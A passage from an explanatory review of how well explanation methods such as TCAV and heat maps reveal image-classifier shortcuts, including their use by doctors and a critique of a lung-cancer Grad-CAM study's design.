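| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
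| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept that the user specifies, such as stripes. It was the only explanation that led people to reject the classifier, and only when they knew what to look for. Heat mams made people more cautious, but only lowered their median answer from 4 to 3, which means they were undecided. The participants saw neither Grad-CAM nor integrated gradients, so another kind of map might have served them better. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some of them.

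When a suspected signal is known and visible, Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps of pictures that contain it, for the class it accompanies in training. A map of a picture without the signal, or for another class, may show nothing.

### Heat maps in the clinic

Doctors disagree about how much they need explanations. In a panel described by Innani and colleagues, 37 experts on AI tests for cancer classed accuracy and generalisability as essential but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues themselves think explanations aren't always required but contribute strongly to trust, especially when a tool is new or a decision is risky. They also caution that gradients are correlational and vary with the scanner, the stain and the institution, so a map that a developer checked in one hospital may need checking again in another. Buyers also have reason to run their own removal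 tests, because a developer can train a network to give misleading maps, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau note.

Some studies report large benefits for doctors. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then with Grad-CAM. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which means about 1 error instead of 30, and their reading time fell by about a quarter.

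The study's design doesn't show how much of this gain came from the maps. The radiologists always saw the plain images first, so they may have been faster and more accurate the second time because they remembered the images. A bright spot on a map also shows that the network has found something, and the network's label alone might have helped as much. A trial could separate these effects by randomising the order of the readings and giving one group of radiologists the label without a map. The maps overlapped well with the lesions that the radiologists had outlined (0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1), but a map can locate tumours well without accurately showing what the classifier used.
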